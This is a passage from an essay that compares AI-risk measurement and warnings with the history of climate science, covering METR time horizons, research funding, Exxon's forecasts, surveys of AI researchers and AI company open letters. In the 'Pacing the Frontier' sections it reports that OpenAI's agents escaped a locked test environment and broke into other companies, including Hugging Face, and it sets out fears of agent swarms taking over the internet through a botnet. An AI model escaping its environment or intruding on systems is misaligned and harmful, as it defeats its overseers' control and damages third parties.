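The most basic difference is that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability*. Even hours of task length seem to be an uneven unit. In a statistical study of METR's data, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

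Unlike Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements, the horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) acknowledges that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes.

Keeling's instruments also had no practical upper limit, since an analyser that could measure 313 ppm could measure 432 ppm once staff had prepared suitable reference gases. METR has to find harder tasks every time the models improve, and each change of tasks can alter the estimates for models it has already tested. In January 2026, the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The revision also cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Keeling's nitrogen correction,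 by contrast, left his trend almost unchanged.

METR publishes most of its data, so other researchers can check its arithmetic. Reanalyses support the trend more strongly than the individual numbers, though the critic Nathan Witkin called the method "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people who had tried a task and failed, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Individual horizons were less secure. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

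These are new analyses of the same measurements, however. Nobody has repeated METR's work from the start with different people and tasks, whereas Mauna Loa has two separate measuring programmes. Companies also decide who may examine their unreleased models, while anyone can sample the air. Even when METR had privileged access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

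The closest thing to an independent check on the chart comes from real work. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A 50% horizon on that work would be only a few hours, although a model had passed 16 hours on METR's tasks in the spring. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that horizons inferred from test scores were 33 to 41 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and Google. OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed the assignments they gave to agents as the agents improved, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If staff assigned harder work, the agents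 improved more than the figures show. Even so, the chart probably exaggerates what the models can do outside a test.

The last difference is that time horizons are harder to link to harm. Physicists can convert the Keeling curve's readings into watts and then, less exactly, into degrees, but nobody can convert a time horizon into a probability that people will lose control of a machine. A model that can do a month of programming might be an obedient assistant. Whether it is dangerous depends on what it tries to do and who can stop it, which METR's tasks do not measure. The strongest link is indirect. According to Chris Painter, METR's president, an intelligence explosion would most likely begin with the full automation of AI research, which includes long software tasks. METR's researchers gave The New York Times their estimates of the chance that one would start in 2026. The estimates ranged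 from less than 1% to around 10%, even though the researchers work with the same measurements every day.

### Does measuring the race speed it up?

Some people in AI safety think these curves do harm. A chart of rising time horizons is also an advertisement, because it shows the product improving. The Keeling curve tracks carbon dioxide, a waste product, so its rise doesn't help oil companies sell fuel. The critics compare the AI curves with Moore's law, which began as an observation and became a target. Moore said in 2000 that it had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every company invested enough to keep up with the curve.

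There is some evidence that METR's chart works in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for the longest horizon, according to The Star, and investors study the chart for signs that the boom is slowing. In January 2026 two partners at Sequoia, a leading venture capital firm, cited METR's measurements and wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the work "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

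It is hard to say how much this has added to the race. When METR published its first chart in March 2025, horizons had been doubling for six years and companies were already spending tens of billions of dollars a year on computing. The scaling laws are a better example of the danger. Nobody can build a model from METR's chart, but Kaplan and Hoffmann showed developers what they would gain from a larger budget and how to divide it between model size and data, which made it less risky to spend heavily on a single model.

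The main reply is that officials also need numbers. In an update to the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries support, experts told policymakers that the best systems' task horizon had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl used the same figures in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* to explain why the report needed an update. Foxphilip's explainer for policy readers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls the chart a key reference for the report. Without such a number, officials would have had to rely on the companies' own claims. METR accepts free computing credits from the companies but no money.

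Compute became a usable measure for governments even earlier. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a rule that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Officials could write these rules because compute has a fixed unit and a company can calculate it before training begins. But compute is an imperfect guide to ability, and Bengio and colleagues noted that the large improvements of 2025 came mostly without larger training runs.

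The dates give some support to the idea that measuring a trend helps prompt governments to act. Five years passed between *AI and Compute* and the first AI safety institutes, compared with 28 between Keeling's 1960 paper and the IPCC, so governments responded faster to AI once somebody was measuring it. But METR's chart did not yet exist in 2023, so it cannot have prompted that year's decisions. By then officials could also see what AI did without a chart, whereas nobody can see or smell an extra hundred parts per million of carbon dioxide. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and anyone with an internet connection could try it.

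## A scientific discipline that takes charge of the risk

Another explanation for the two histories is that climate had a sponsoring discipline, a science that took on the risk as its own subject. Keeling's grants were rarely secure, but he always had somewhere to work. The Scripps Institution gave him a laboratory and colleagues who understood why his readings mattered, and when one agency stopped funding him, an official at another usually knew who he was. Wiener and Good also had secure jobs, but no department expected them to study the danger they had described, and nobody took over the work when they stopped.

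### What a discipline supplies

A discipline provides jobs that let researchers spend decades on a question, and it trains students to continue the work when those researchers retire. It has instruments that few individuals could afford and journals whose reviewers can tell good results from bad ones. It also gives funding officials people they can trust. A group of concerned individuals may have an equally good argument, but its work tends to end when its members lose interest or die.

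Callendar was a concerned individual who, according to Weart in the American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), did the most important research on the greenhouse effect in the first half of the century in his spare time. The professionals of his day did little with the subject. National weather services spent large sums on observations, mostly to help aviation, but used the data for daily forecasts and seldom for research. In 1953 an advisory committee told the US government that modest research at its Weather Bureau had suffered a "slow, almost lingering death". The Bureau's few climatologists mostly compiled averages. Having an established profession called climatology was therefore not enough, and the subject revived only when money arrived from elsewhere.

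### Money meant for other things

After the Second World War, the US Navy began funding basic research through its Office of Naval Research, and the other services followed. Officers expected to need scientists again and wanted to understand every environment in which they might fight, from the ocean depths to the top of the atmosphere. The Navy office had a general contract with Scripps that covered many projects, including Revelle and Suess's work on carbon dioxide. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, supported Anderson, the Los Alamos scientist who doubted Revelle's figure, because it needed to know where radioactive waste would go. His collaborator James Arnold had a grant from the Army's Office of Ordnance Research, although his proposal did not suggest any use for ordnance, according to the American Institute of Physics.

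Bomb tests also produced data on how the ocean mixes. In May 1955 the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission exploded a nuclear depth charge a few thousand feet underwater. Revelle's team found that the residue had spread into sheets covering a hundred square kilometres but only a metre thick, because water in one layer hardly mixed with water in the next. Waste that entered the upper layer might therefore stay there for years, and so might carbon dioxide. Neither sponsor had any interest in carbon dioxide, and Weart notes that the military had paid for this finding without ever thinking to look for it.

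The International Geophysical Year brought in much more money. It ran for 18 months from July 1957, and its organisers had won over governments with idealism about international cooperation and the promise of data with military uses. In *Origin and Design*, a history of the IPCC's beginnings, the political scientist Tora Skodvin cites a description of it as the first large-scale example of governments cooperating in research. Carbon dioxide research was a low priority, but the budget was large enough to fund a little of it.

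Harry Wexler, the Weather Bureau official who backed Keeling's analysers, did more than anyone else in government to secure that share. He also helped Revelle get funds for measuring carbon dioxide. AIP compares officials of this period to Renaissance princes, who gave money to people they trusted. Geophysics was still small enough for its leaders to know one another, so Wexler could back Keeling, a promising young chemist, without first proving that warming was dangerous.

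The Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched during the Geophysical Year, frightened Congress into spending more on science. In 1960 Congress established the National Center for Atmospheric Research with 14 member universities, and federal funding for meteorological research rose sixfold in real terms between 1958 and 1967. In the mid-1960s federal agencies spent about $50 million a year on meteorological research, but only a few percent of that, perhaps $2 million, went to climate change.

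### Weather models and weather services

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design some of the first computers, wanted to use them to predict the weather. He told the Navy that he also hoped to calculate the general circulation of the atmosphere, which might one day show how to change a region's climate deliberately. He had warfare in mind, and he thought climate might become a more powerful weapon than the nuclear bomb.

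A weather model divides the air into boxes and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how conditions in each box change over a short interval, then repeats the calculation many times. Forecasters start with today's measurements and stop after a few days. Climate modellers run a similar program for simulated years, ignore individual storms and average the results, then do the same with more carbon dioxide. They have to add slow processes that forecasters can neglect, such as the warming of the oceans, but they can take most of the equations from weather models.

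Meteorologists could therefore work on climate as an extension of what their employers already wanted. In 1955 the Weather Bureau opened a unit to model the general circulation. It grew into the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, where Manabe and Wetherald later made their calculation. At the National Center for Atmospheric Research, computer modelling had its own budget line from the beginning, so the expensive climate studies went ahead routinely.

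Weather services also had an international organisation. Storms cross borders, so the services had exchanged observations since the nineteenth century. In 1950 they came together in the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). It became a United Nations agency and has coordinated observations through its World Weather Watch since 1963. In the early 1960s the UN General Assembly asked the WMO to work with the International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of scientific bodies, on the opportunities satellites had created. The two founded the Global Atmospheric Research Programme in 1967, and Bert Bolin, later the IPCC's first chairman, led its organising committee.

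In 1974 the UN General Assembly asked the WMO to study climate change. The WMO's experts reported in 1977 that scientists expected greenhouse warming, and the organisation convened a World Climate Conference in 1979. Governments gave this work to an organisation that already had staff, member states and a professional interest in the atmosphere, so they did not have to create a new one at any of these steps.

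### Slade's carbon dioxide office

For a few years in the late 1970s, the US government had an official whose main task was research on global warming. In March 1975 Michael MacCracken, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, wrote to a colleague that energy planners wanted to rely on coal for the next century without paying enough attention to carbon dioxide. His letter helped start a federal programme, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Climate Change in the 1970s*, which draws on the papers of William Elliott, a scientist who worked on the programme.

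In 1977 David Slade, a manager at the federal energy research agency, set up a study group under Alvin Weinberg, a veteran nuclear administrator. Weinberg had earlier called the climatic effects of energy production "everyone's problem, and therefore no one's problem". He also advocated nuclear power, the main alternative to coal. Slade then founded an Office of Carbon Dioxide Research, and his agency became part of the new Department of Energy.

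The programme's draft plan had five parts: the carbon cycle, climate modelling, the effects of warming, its social and economic consequences, and ways to reduce it. The order was logical, since modellers need to know how much carbon dioxide will stay in the air, and estimating the effects requires a model. The department was spending $1.5 million a year on the subject in 1977, and Slade's plans called for $20 to $30 million. His budget doubled three times by 1980, which would make about $12 million from that starting point, though some of it was transferred from other programmes.

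The office made enemies quickly. *The U.S. Department of Energy and the Carbon Dioxide Issue* (Slade, 1980) described a cooperative effort with the National Science Foundation, NOAA and others, but those agencies had their own plans and disliked Slade's. In 1978 Congress made NOAA the lead agency for climate. Researchers complained about the paperwork, and one of Slade's own staff said that carbon dioxide had been "meetinged to death". Wallace Broecker, a leading geochemist who wanted more research, gave the programme a B. Its budget stopped growing in 1980. The following year the Reagan administration removed Slade and ended nearly everything he had started except carbon dioxide monitoring.

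The IPCC was founded seven years later, so climate scientists evidently didn't need a central office to reach that point. Climate research was difficult to abolish because it was part of so many other subjects. Other agencies also suffered under Reagan, but NOAA, the National Science Foundation and NASA all kept some climate research going under budgets for weather, oceans or satellites.

### AI as a capability

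AI researchers had many of the same advantages, and sometimes the same patrons. The Office of Naval Research paid for the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented to the press in 1958. In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) became the main American sponsor of AI. In 1963 it gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology more than $2 million for Project MAC, which combined AI with work on sharing computers among many users. That grant was about as large as a year's federal spending on climate change. ARPA also knew whom to fund, and AIP names it as one of the few places where the old personal style of patronage survived into the 1980s.

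A shortage of money or talent therefore can't explain why nobody studied the danger. The sponsors of the two fields wanted different things. The Navy wanted to know how the oceans behaved, so an accurate answer was useful even if it was bad news. ARPA wanted computers that could do new things. If a program did something its author had not intended, his grant paid him to fix the fault and move on. Oceanographers who studied radioactive waste could learn by accident that carbon dioxide would stay in the air. AI researchers were much less likely to learn by accident whether people could control a machine cleverer than themselves, because their own machines were nowhere near that clever.

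Cybernetics, Wiener's own study of control, had the best claim to the problem. Between 1946 and 1953 a private medical charity, the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, brought mathematicians, physiologists and anthropologists together for ten conferences on it. But cybernetics never became a stable profession. Wiener announced in 1947 that he would publish no more work that might help the military, which cut him off from the richest source of research money. In 1952 he broke with Warren McCulloch, the brain scientist who chaired the conferences, and with McCulloch's younger colleagues. When John McCarthy planned a summer workshop at Dartmouth College for 1956, he called its subject "artificial intelligence", partly, he later explained, to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Engineers, brain scientists and management theorists took the parts of cybernetics they could use, and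 found little use for Wiener's warning.

Governments had no service that could have taken up the warning about intelligent machines. They had founded weather services because sailors, farmers and pilots needed forecasts, but no one needed daily reports on what computers could do. Universities opened computer science departments to train people to build and program computers. Even in 2009, when the AAAI panel recommended research on understanding complex systems, no agency was responsible for funding it.

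### From two small institutes to a thousand people

The first organisations to work on the danger full-time began outside computer science. The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, depended on private donors. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. It was part of the philosophy faculty and studied many threats to the human future besides AI. Both institutes could pay a few people to think and write about the problem, but they had no instruments and didn't offer AI students a standard career path.

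The Oxford institute also shows the risk of depending on a discipline with other concerns. In 2020 the philosophy faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money, and it closed in April 2024, when public interest in its subject was greater than ever. Some of the institute's ideas and people had already moved elsewhere, so its closure did less damage than it would have ten years earlier.

The change began around 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that used most of it for grants to researchers, many of them in university computer science. At the time, probably no more than 50 people in the world, and perhaps closer to 30, worked full-time on severe risks from AI. By 2022 there were about 400, and by 2025 about 1,100, with some 600 doing technical work and the rest working on policy and related questions. These estimates come from staff lists and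 websites, and probably miss people whose employers do not describe them as safety staff.

The number of papers has grown faster. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by main focus. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Silva criticizes the field for neglecting racism and other harms that people already suffer. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics, which covers problems such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

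The count overstates research on loss of control, the danger that Turing and Wiener described, because Silva's definition of safety also covers misuse, weapons and research on interpreting AI models. But even if only a tenth of the 2025 papers were about loss of control, there would be nearly four times as many of them as all the safety papers from 2020.

Governments still have no single discipline to consult about AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a bibliometric study, used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. It classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics, and only 609 as a mix of the two. An official who asks what to worry about may therefore get quite different answers from safety researchers and ethics researchers, who rarely write about each other's subject.

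AI safety no longer lacks students. Its research fellowships, some of which accept fewer than 3% of applicants, were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people who worked in the field the year before. Finding jobs for these graduates may now be harder than recruiting them.

### Which came first?

Climate science was not a unified discipline before 1988 either. Skodvin notes that the term was not in use after the war, when oceanographers, meteorologists and others did the research without coordination, and that the founding of the IPCC helped make the field more unified. In 1966 a US National Academy of Sciences panel had already complained that the subject had "no single natural advocate" in the federal government. Weart describes specialists in computer models, glaciers and sunspots who may never have heard of one another and so could not lobby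 together for money. When some of them tried to organise a national programme in the 1970s, getting a law through Congress took four years, and the resulting office had a weak mandate and a few million dollars.

These facts rule out the simplest version of the explanation, in which a discipline called climate science took charge of the risk and then persuaded governments to found the IPCC. In the 1950s, no single science took full charge of it. Oceanographers and meteorologists had the staff, instruments and money, but they saw warming as one interesting question among many. That was enough for Revelle and Keeling, who could study carbon dioxide in the air as ordinary geochemistry, publish in the usual journals and seek money from the usual patrons, whether or not anyone feared warming.

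On the climate side, established sciences came first, then the WMO and its research programmes, then the IPCC, and only then a field whose members commonly called themselves climate scientists. Being split between disciplines probably slowed the scientists down. A united profession might have won a strong national programme in the 1970s, but the separate disciplines at least kept the research going until governments wanted an assessment.

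For machine intelligence the order was different. Governments began to found AI safety institutes in 2023, and by Silva's count, more safety papers appeared in 2025 than in the previous five years combined. Official action therefore did not require a large research field. The new institutes don't account for all the later growth either, since ChatGPT's success attracted researchers and money at the same time. The lack of a discipline explains the decades before 2015 better than it explains 2023. In those decades, loss of control was not a normal subject of study in any neighbouring science, so each generation of writers had to start the argument again.

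Revelle worked for a university and Wexler for a weather service, not for coal companies. Many AI safety researchers, by contrast, work for the companies that build the most capable models. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that in early 2026 Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business data from public sources, identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimate was too low but declined to supply their own figures.

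## Warning about one's own field's product

Who employs the people giving a warning may also help to explain the two histories. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Climate scientists warned about an industry that was not theirs.
2. AI researchers would have to warn about what they build.
3. People tend to under-report dangers in their own work.
4. AI's warnings therefore came late, or from outsiders.

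The early history mostly fits the argument that researchers avoid warning about what their own field makes. Wiener wrote no AI programs, and Samuel, who published a refutation of his warning, had written one. The AAAI panel of 2009 also thought the fears were exaggerated. Turing and Good fit less well, since both had worked on some of the first computers. The argument is also only right if AI researchers saw a danger and kept quiet about it, but Samuel attacked Wiener's idea openly for twenty years and seems to have sincerely disbelieved it. Researchers also sometimes warn about their own work, as a group of biologists did in 1974 when they called for a halt to some of their own experiments.

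### Exxon's private forecasts

Most of the scientists who warned about carbon dioxide worked for universities or governments, but oil companies employed climate scientists too. In 1977 James Black, a scientist at Exxon, gave the company's Management Committee a private briefing. It included a graph of projected warming from carbon dioxide that would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years.

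Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tested the accuracy of the company's forecasts. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications for temperature forecasts based on a stated path for carbon dioxide, and found 16, dating from 1977 to 2003. They compared each one with the warming measured up to 2019, both in degrees per decade and in degrees per unit of radiative forcing. The second measure avoids counting a wrong guess about how much fuel people would burn as an error in the climate model.

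Ten of the 16 forecasts matched the measured rate of warming within statistical uncertainty, and 12 did when the forcing was taken into account. The 16 forecasts averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 forecasts by academic and government scientists. Supran and colleagues also gave each forecast a skill score, in which 100% is perfect and zero is no better than assuming the temperature will not change. The company's forecasts averaged 67% and the other 18 averaged 69%.

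Exxon's scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the forecasts, made 11 of those 12 with academic co-authors, and took the other four from outside sources, so the forecasts did not independently confirm academic science. Still, the figures show that people inside the industry could see the danger as clearly as anyone else.

The company's public statements were very different. A 1988 internal memo described the company's strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said climate projections were mostly "sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 ppm of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450 ppm, because "the models simply are not that good". A 1982 forecast by Exxon staff had put the difference at 1.3°C, and the formula in the section on calculable mechanisms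 gives about 1.2°C.

The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for Supran and colleagues' study, and two of its three authors have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell those companies' shares. These interests are a reason to check the work, which anyone can do by laying the company's graphs over the temperature record.

Exxon's scientists told their managers about the danger of global warming and published some of their forecasts in journals. The company contradicted them in public, but the scientists themselves did not under-report the danger. Exxon could spread doubt but could not keep the danger secret, because universities and government laboratories had reached the same conclusion.

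If AI companies kept quiet, outsiders would find it harder to make up for their silence, because they can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns outside their companies, as reported in South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. These employees wanted to report dangers in their own work but, like Exxon's scientists, were held back by their employer's control over what they could say. They were unusual in complaining openly, and their letter doesn't show how many colleagues had concerns and said nothing.

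### What AI researchers answered in private

A confidential questionnaire is a better guide to what researchers think, because their answers will not affect their careers. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked them to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

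| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Wanted society to give AI safety research more priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | About half |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) calls the 2023 survey the largest of its kind. A journal version followed in 2026, but its answers date from October 2023, before most of the progress described in the section on AI's measured trends.

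In 2016, well before ChatGPT, at least half of the respondents gave a 5% chance or more to an outcome as bad as extinction. Few AI researchers said anything like this in public, which fits the claim that they under-reported the danger. It also fits a milder explanation, that they had never thought much about the question until somebody asked. The rise in support for safety research suggests that many were still making up their minds.

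The 5% figure is imprecise. In the two later surveys, AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median was again 5%. It asked others the same question but limited the cause to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task also moved 13 years closer, to 2047, yet the median risk stayed at 5%. Most respondents were probably expressing a rough level of worry rather than a calculated probability.

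About five in six people invited in 2023 did not reply. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but the worried members of every group may still have been more likely to answer. There is also little to check the result against. AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked members of an online forum for recent surveys with similar results, and could name only two earlier ones, one of them also by Grace's group.

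No comparable survey exists from Samuel's time, so nobody knows how many of his colleagues had private doubts. Their publications suggest that most did not take the danger seriously. An interest in the field's success may have helped them dismiss the danger, but dismissing it is different from seeing it and keeping quiet.

### The builders begin to warn

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to give the danger of human extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. It invited experts and public figures to sign. According to the *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and signing would let them see how many others shared those concerns. The organisers therefore believed that people in the field were more worried than they said.

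The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the statement, which warned that their product might be catastrophic but asked them for no restrictions. They had been unwilling to sign a Future of Life Institute letter two months earlier that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed that letter, but Elon Musk was the only AI company leader to do so, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*.

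The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, came almost entirely from employees of AI companies. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The letter, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced on his website, described "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. It did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains.

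A copy of the list from launch day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), contains 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, known for his work on scaling laws. Joseph Carlsmith, the philosopher who multiplied six probabilities to estimate the risk, also signed as an Anthropic employee, so some of the outsiders had by then joined the companies. The total passed 1,200 within a day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

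Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signatories, 267 people, withheld their names. Some may value their privacy, but others probably feared for their careers, even though their executives had signed. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI endorsed the letter's aims as a company. Most employees of the four companies did not sign. They may have disagreed with the letter, been nervous about signing it or never got round to it.

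As these letters show, AI's builders have supplied some of the most prominent warnings since 2023, though their lack of distance from the product may have delayed warnings before then. Their warnings may also have influenced governments more than outsiders' warnings did. The Bletchley Declaration followed the extinction statement by about five months, while climate scientists waited decades for the IPCC despite their distance from the oil industry. ChatGPT's success also contributed to the faster response, so the builders' warnings do not fully explain it.

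### Amodei's essay

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents, with the same faults, could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet.

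He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to allow this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

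Amodei also explained why he had not favoured a pause in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone to much effect, so he thought researchers would have learned little from the extra time. A critic could reply that a pause would also have hurt Anthropic's business, because it was then a young company trying to catch up with OpenAI, but that would not make his stated reason false.

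The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company endorsed the essay within two days, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. A day later President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

### Confession or advertisement?

American courts sometimes accept a statement against interest from a person who is not there to testify, on the theory that people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. Exxon's internal forecasts are persuasive for the same reason. By this logic, a warning from someone who builds AI should count for more than one from a philosopher.

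However, a warning about AI may not be against the builder's interest. Nobody buys petrol because it warms the planet, so an oil company gains nothing by admitting that it does. But a model that could take over the internet is a powerful model, and AI companies sell their models on how powerful they are. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) grants that Amodei may be sincere, but points out that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow. The company was also preparing to go public and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market.

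Other critics suspect a bid for favourable rules. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which is one answer to Trump's question. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that established companies can afford to comply with costly rules that would ruin new ones. It also alleges that METR, one of the evaluators Amodei favours, gets part of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president. The worry extends beyond Anthropic's opponents. Experts surveyed on the future of AI by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, named regulatory capture by AI companies as one of their top concerns.

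Climate scientists have faced a similar charge, that they exaggerate warming to win grants. Revelle's testimony gave the charge some basis. But his interest in research money did not make him wrong about carbon dioxide, and a company that profits from a warning about AI may also be right. Motives matter mainly when people cannot check the claim themselves.

The oil industry unintentionally provided a way to check whether the prospect of grants had inflated academic climate forecasts. If it had, scientists employed by an oil company should have predicted less warming, but they predicted almost exactly the same amount. AI has no such comparison because there is no agreed way to calculate the danger. People who distrust Amodei cannot ask a scientist with the opposite interest to redo his calculations, so they can only judge whether he is sincere.

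### What would settle it

The timing of Amodei's essay is consistent with both alarm at events and a wish to promote his company. It appeared two months after the attack on Hugging Face and about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading.

Private records would be much better evidence. Exxon's managers heard a more alarming account than the public did. If AI companies' warnings are mainly promotion, their internal messages should be calmer than their essays. The little we know of private opinion doesn't fit that pattern. The researchers who gave extinction a 5% chance in 2016 were answering a questionnaire and had nothing to sell. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, one of the July signatories, resigned in September, he said that the people building these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there,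 agreed with him and put his own estimate above 10% within ten years. Both men spoke publicly, so their remarks are weaker evidence than a memo that nobody expected to leak.

Critics also look for sacrifice by those who give the warnings. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf noted that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the sale of shares. The sale went ahead in November. Later that month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) described Anthropic's voluntary measures. The company had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It also planned to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Amodei wanted the law to require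 a wait of 60 to 90 days.

These steps required some sacrifice, though less than the warning might seem to call for. Anthropic released two new frontier models in the same month, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. The blogger thezvi concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

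Making only small sacrifices does not prove the companies insincere either. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. They might all prefer a slower race, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and barely reduces the danger. A sincere company in that position would keep building and ask for rules that bind everyone, but so would a cynical one that expected the rules to hurt its rivals more.

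The details of the proposed rules are better evidence of motive. An industry that wanted regulation for its own benefit would normally ask for a national law that overrides stricter state laws, and for protection from lawsuits if it complies. Under Amodei's proposal, states could still pass tougher laws, and a company that followed the rules could still be sued for harm it caused. Some of his other requests would plainly help Anthropic. He wanted to block chip exports to China and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic was also missing from a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, although the company says it has never advocated banning them.

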